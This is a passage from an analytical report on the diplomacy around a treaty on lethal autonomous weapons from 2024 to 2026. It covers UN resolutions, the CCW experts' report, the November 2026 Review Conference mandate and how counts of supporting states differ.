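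Governments' reasons also differed widely. Australia rejected a human control standard, arguing that the laws of war do not expressly require one. Canada had not taken a position on a treaty and said it was unclear what gaps a new instrument would fill. China wanted to divide lethal autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones and prohibit only the latter, following the example of the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. This looks like a two-tier approach, but how much it would prohibit depends on which weapons count as unacceptable. China also wanted to keep the consensus rule. Cuba wanted to go further than the campaign by banning the manufacture and possession of fully autonomous weapons and regulating semi-autonomous ones, including drones.

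States also disagreed about which weapons to discuss. In the Secretary-General's July 2024 report to the UN General Assembly, several states suggested leaving out certain air and missile defence systems. They argued that these are defensive, follow predictable rules and have been used for decades without legal controversy. The campaign's definition can include such systems, but the campaign would regulate rather than ban them if a person could keep control.

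Charlie Linney and Xiaomin Tang of the peacebuilding organisation Saferworld also wanted binding rules, but they were less optimistic about the debate than the campaign was. In *AI and autonomous weapons systems* (2024), they reported widespread agreement on the risks and the need for regulation, but "radically divergent views" on what form it might take. They saw disputes over the definition, the forum and whether existing law was already sufficient.

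*Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025), by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, cautions against making the division too neat. It found that governments weigh many factors in forming their positions but rarely express them in international debates, so the only question can seem to be whether to negotiate a binding instrument. That makes both sides' counts of supporting states less reliable, because a state on the pro-treaty list might reject a strict text and one on the CCW list might accept a mild one.

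The campaign had a better argument than the number of delegates. If Article 36's count of more than 110 states was right, a majority of the UN's members had spoken in favour of a binding instrument. That makes a strong case that a treaty had majority support, though not consensus in the Geneva sense, because some governments objected.

### Would a treaty without the hesitant states work?

The objectors included several of the countries most able to build the weapons. Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, then a research intern at the VCDNP, argued in a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that a treaty's supporters should not go ahead without them. According to VCDNP's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference* (2024), he saw the conference as an attempt to push states to break with the existing talks, which were too slow for supporters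 of a strict treaty.

He thought such a break could do a lot of harm and achieve little. If supporters wrote a strict treaty without considering the hesitant states, those states would have little reason to join, and the treaty would have little practical effect. The split might also irreparably damage the existing talks, in which the hesitant states were at least still taking part.

Hoppenbrouwers proposed that supporters keep working in the existing talks and aim for a more lenient binding treaty, with stricter voluntary measures alongside it, to get as many hesitant states as possible to take part. He admitted that this would be very difficult and might not get supporters what they wanted even if it went well. But he argued that preventing harm through diplomacy means dealing with "states that are willing to inflict this harm".

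Campaign members had already answered much of this. Human Rights Watch mainly argued that the consensus rule had kept the existing talks from producing anything substantial. A more lenient treaty would face the same veto. Steve Goose's objection to voluntary codes of conduct also covered political declarations, and the United States had issued one on military AI in November 2023. That declaration accepts that autonomous weapons have legitimate battlefield uses, as long as armies follow international law and keep the weapons within a responsible human chain of command.

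Bilgeri made a similar case from the Austrian side. He didn't think soft law would stop governments from pushing the limits of what is allowed, and he shared Minor's fear that the most advanced states would set the rules by default. Austria was more positive about the alternatives in its official submission. It credited the CCW with helping to build agreement on the two-tier approach and called the American declaration a valuable complement to other work.

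Each side criticizes the other's plan more convincingly than it defends its own. Hoppenbrouwers is right that a treaty binds only the states that join it, even if it can also influence others. But his own plan requires the hesitant states to accept some binding rules, which they had not done in ten years of talks. His voluntary measures have a similar weakness, since a government that refuses to be bound by strict rules may stop following voluntary ones when they become inconvenient. The campaign could explain how to get a treaty past a veto, but not how to get the countries with the veto to obey it.

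## Did treaty negotiations follow?

By the end of November 2026, no forum had begun to negotiate a treaty. Whenever governments came close to deciding on negotiations, they settled for a lesser step. The campaign had still got some of what it asked for, including a UN meeting open to every member state and a draft text from the CCW's experts.

### The General Assembly, 2024 and 2025

Two months after the Vienna conference, Secretary-General António Guterres finished the report that states had requested in resolution 78/241. The 179-page report, dated 1 July 2024, went to the UN General Assembly. His own account of definitions, concerns and past talks takes up roughly the first twenty pages. Submissions fill most of the rest, and they gave the campaign a record of governments' views to quote.

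The campaign wanted the Assembly to open negotiations that autumn. Instead, on 2 December 2024, the Assembly adopted a resolution that provided for informal consultations in New York. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that 166 states voted for the resolution, Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, and 15 states abstained.

At the CCW's annual meeting in November, the campaign had already complained that a small number of states, which it did not name, had worked to "drastically lower the ambition of the resolution" (Stop Killer Robots, 2024). It said most of them had an interest in developing the weapons. As a result, the Assembly would not mandate negotiations that year, and formal work would stay in the CCW for the time being. The campaign still welcomed the consultations, because countries outside the CCW could take part and raise ethics and human rights. The lower ambition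 may help explain the large majority, since a government could vote for two days of talks without committing to a treaty.

Officials from 96 countries attended the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025, including at least two dozen countries that had not joined the CCW. Algeria, El Salvador and Ireland argued that autonomous weapons threaten the right to life. Many states called for a treaty, and Human Rights Watch reported that most wanted a strict ban on unpredictable weapons.

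In Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025), Marit Seyer of the campaign's Austrian branch said that Austria's conference "stands out as a major moment" and had shown strong political will to set legal limits. She thanked the governments that had organised regional meetings and said that together these efforts had moved the issue beyond Geneva. She asked states to meet again under the Assembly and prepare a more ambitious resolution, with the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026.

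In the 2025 resolution, which 156 states supported, governments again did not launch treaty negotiations. They only encouraged one another to "conduct further exchanges", without saying where or how. Stop Killer Robots called the failure to launch negotiations "extremely disappointing".

Austria, the campaign's closest ally among governments, had led the work on these resolutions. Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, explained that they were meant to "democratize" the discussion by including every UN member, and to show the CCW's experts that the wider world expected results. He said one forum was not enough, but he hoped the CCW would make the decision on negotiations. The campaign had hoped the Assembly would offer a way to bypass the CCW, but for the moment Austria was using it to put pressure on the CCW.

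### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Delegates skipped the general debate and set 2026 dates for two more sessions of the Group of Governmental Experts, followed by a Review Conference, the larger meeting that CCW members hold every five years.

Since 2024 the group's Dutch chair had been revising a "rolling text", a draft of possible treaty elements, as governments commented on it. By the last session, which began on 31 August 2026, many governments were ready to negotiate from it. Guterres and the ICRC's president had renewed their joint appeal on 25 August. The Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) noted that the two wanted bans and restrictions but did not call for a blanket ban.

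The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In it, governments described a lethal autonomous weapons system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. After twelve years of talks this was an achievement, but the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that it leaves important questions open. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. Sari thinks that under the looser wording, any sensor or computer that can feed information to a network of weapons might count as part of an autonomous weapons system. The chair maintained that the new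 wording meant the same as the old.

The report's other provisions overlap with the campaign's "positive obligations". Governments agreed that complying with the laws of war requires human judgement and control. They listed limits on types of target and on an operation's duration, area and scale, and said users should be able to stop a weapon where feasible. They also called for measures against biased data and people's tendency to trust machines too readily, and said that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine.

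But the campaign got neither of the bans it wanted. The ICRC pointed out that the experts had failed to agree on specific prohibitions and had mainly restated general principles. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was dropped from the final text.

Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the draft. The final version drops references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and the design and development of weapons. It covers only international humanitarian law, whereas the draft covered all international law. The cuts removed central parts of the campaign's case, including two of its conditions for meaningful human control and the ethical basis for its proposed ban on targeting people. Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations. That seems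 right for rules on using the weapons, but supporters of a ban on targeting people would have had to start almost from the beginning.

### The proposals before the Review Conference

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW negotiate a new protocol within a single year, with 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft by the end of them. Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's executive director, welcomed the plan and said that only a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument by a deadline would be enough (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). By then, there were also reports of autonomous weapons killing civilians in Ukraine.

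On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations a year and a draft protocol in 2028. The campaign insisted on one year. It also said that a mandate for anything less than a protocol, or with no specified outcome, would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

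On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The United States had voted for Austria's first resolution in 2023, which did not call for negotiations. The 2026 text did not call for the instrument to be binding. The full Assembly normally votes on such committee drafts in December.

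On 4 November, the United States proposed that the experts spend five more years on a non-binding instrument, with a first version by the end of 2029. According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), Washington argued that governments could adopt and update voluntary rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate regimes for countries that ratified it and those that did not. It added that nobody had shown these weapons to be inherently indiscriminate and that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the risk to civilians. The last argument does not address the campaign's moral objection to targeting people.

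### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately objected to the agenda. The states never adopted the agenda or the rules of procedure, and Russia kept out observers, including the European Union. As in 2023, the delegates carried on informally.

About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. Germany backed an "international instrument" but not a binding protocol, although Klare had counted it among the supporters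 of treaty negotiations in Vienna.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest account of the drafting. Løvold openly favours a treaty and relies partly on delegates' accounts of the closed sessions. Schialer's plan for a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

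On Friday the supporters began to make concessions. A "framework protocol", a term nobody could fully explain, became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol". The presumption was then dropped. At about two on Saturday morning the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries pressing for rules, including Austria, conceded because they feared leaving with nothing.

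Under the mandate they adopted, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without prejudging its nature. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) gives the details of the final document. The instrument should set out how the laws of war apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how to put those rules into practice. The experts will also consider whether those laws need to be codified and developed. They will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the CCW's members in 2028. Their report must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

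The 2028 date matches Schialer's proposal, and the ten days match the American one. Legal force remained unresolved. The final document does not name the governments that objected or give their reasons.

This was some progress. Under the old mandate, quoted by the United Nations (2025), the experts could only "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, and now they are to write the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry called the new mandate a significant step forward. But the experts must also adopt their report by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028, just as they could block negotiations in 2026.

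The campaign called the result disappointing and the lowest common denominator, according to a Swissinfo report excerpted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Van Rooijen said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". By the standard the campaign had set in October, states should have rejected this mandate because it specified neither a protocol nor any other legal outcome, but Austria and its partners accepted it. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but thought the large majority in favour of negotiations had sent a strong signal.

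After Vienna, Hoppenbrouwers advised seeking a lenient binding treaty with voluntary measures alongside it. The night's bargaining also partly tested that advice. Supporters offered something close to it, an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts, and Russia still would not agree to negotiate. This weakens the case for waiting for a compromise inside the CCW, though it doesn't prove that a treaty without Russia would work.

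### Why the counts of supporters don't form one series

The campaign and its members published several counts of supportive governments between 2024 and 2026. Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* midway through the Review Conference. Two months earlier, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the campaign's research team, Automated Decision Research, had given counts of both 76 and 130. Support did not collapse and then recover, although the figures seem to show this when read in date order.

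| Count | Date | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 110 | May 2024 | Article 36 | States that had spoken in favour of a legally binding instrument |
| More than 120 | November 2024 | Stop Killer Robots | States that had called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument |
| 76 | September 2026 | Automated Decision Research | States willing to negotiate an instrument from the CCW experts' text |
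| 98 | November 2026 | Stop Killer Robots | States supporting a binding instrument at the middle of the Review Conference |
| 130 | September and November 2026 | Automated Decision Research | States that had expressed general support for a binding instrument since monitoring began |

The figures of 110, 120 and 130 are the closest to a series, but their definitions vary. In November 2024 the campaign said the 120 had called for negotiations. Six months later Seyer said they had affirmed the need for a treaty to maintain meaningful human control. A government could do one without the other. The 130 is also a running total of statements made over many years, so it may still include governments that have since lost interest.

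The 76 states had said they would negotiate from the text on the table, but some had never explicitly asked for a binding instrument. Their number grew from 46 at the end of 2025, mainly because 26 more countries declared their support in March 2026, some of them through a joint statement by the African Group. Seventy of the 76 belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. The 76 had supported drafts that predated the final session, so the figure doesn't show that they were all satisfied with the weaker text that session produced.

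The 98 are most likely the governments that backed a binding instrument at the conference, alone or through a group. Countries outside the CCW had no vote there, so the gap between 98 and 130 does not mean that 32 governments changed their minds.

There are fewer opponents, about a dozen worldwide by Van Rooijen's estimate, but they are more prominent in the talks than that number suggests. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 countries that spoke most at the experts' March 2026 session, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had declared no position.

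### Which of these steps can be traced to Vienna?

Seyer's speech shows that the campaign still found Vienna useful a year later, but it isn't evidence that the conference led governments to act. The clearest direct link is the Chair's Summary, which Austria sent to Guterres for his report.

States had set most of the timetable in late 2023, before the conference. Seven countries called for a protocol in October 2026, and all except Panama had been in the group that put forward the first Assembly resolution in 2023. They based their proposal on the experts' text, not on Austria's Summary.

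When Kmentt described the history of Austria's work to Asian diplomats in April 2026, he left out the Vienna conference, where he had read out the Summary. He began with a joint statement by 70 states in 2022 and then moved on to the resolutions. His hosts had asked mainly about the General Assembly, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thought of the conference.

The conference may still have encouraged some governments to publicly support a binding instrument. The number of states in favour passed 120 within seven months, but the West African appeal came just before Vienna and the UN debate followed in the autumn, so the totals alone cannot show how much each event contributed.
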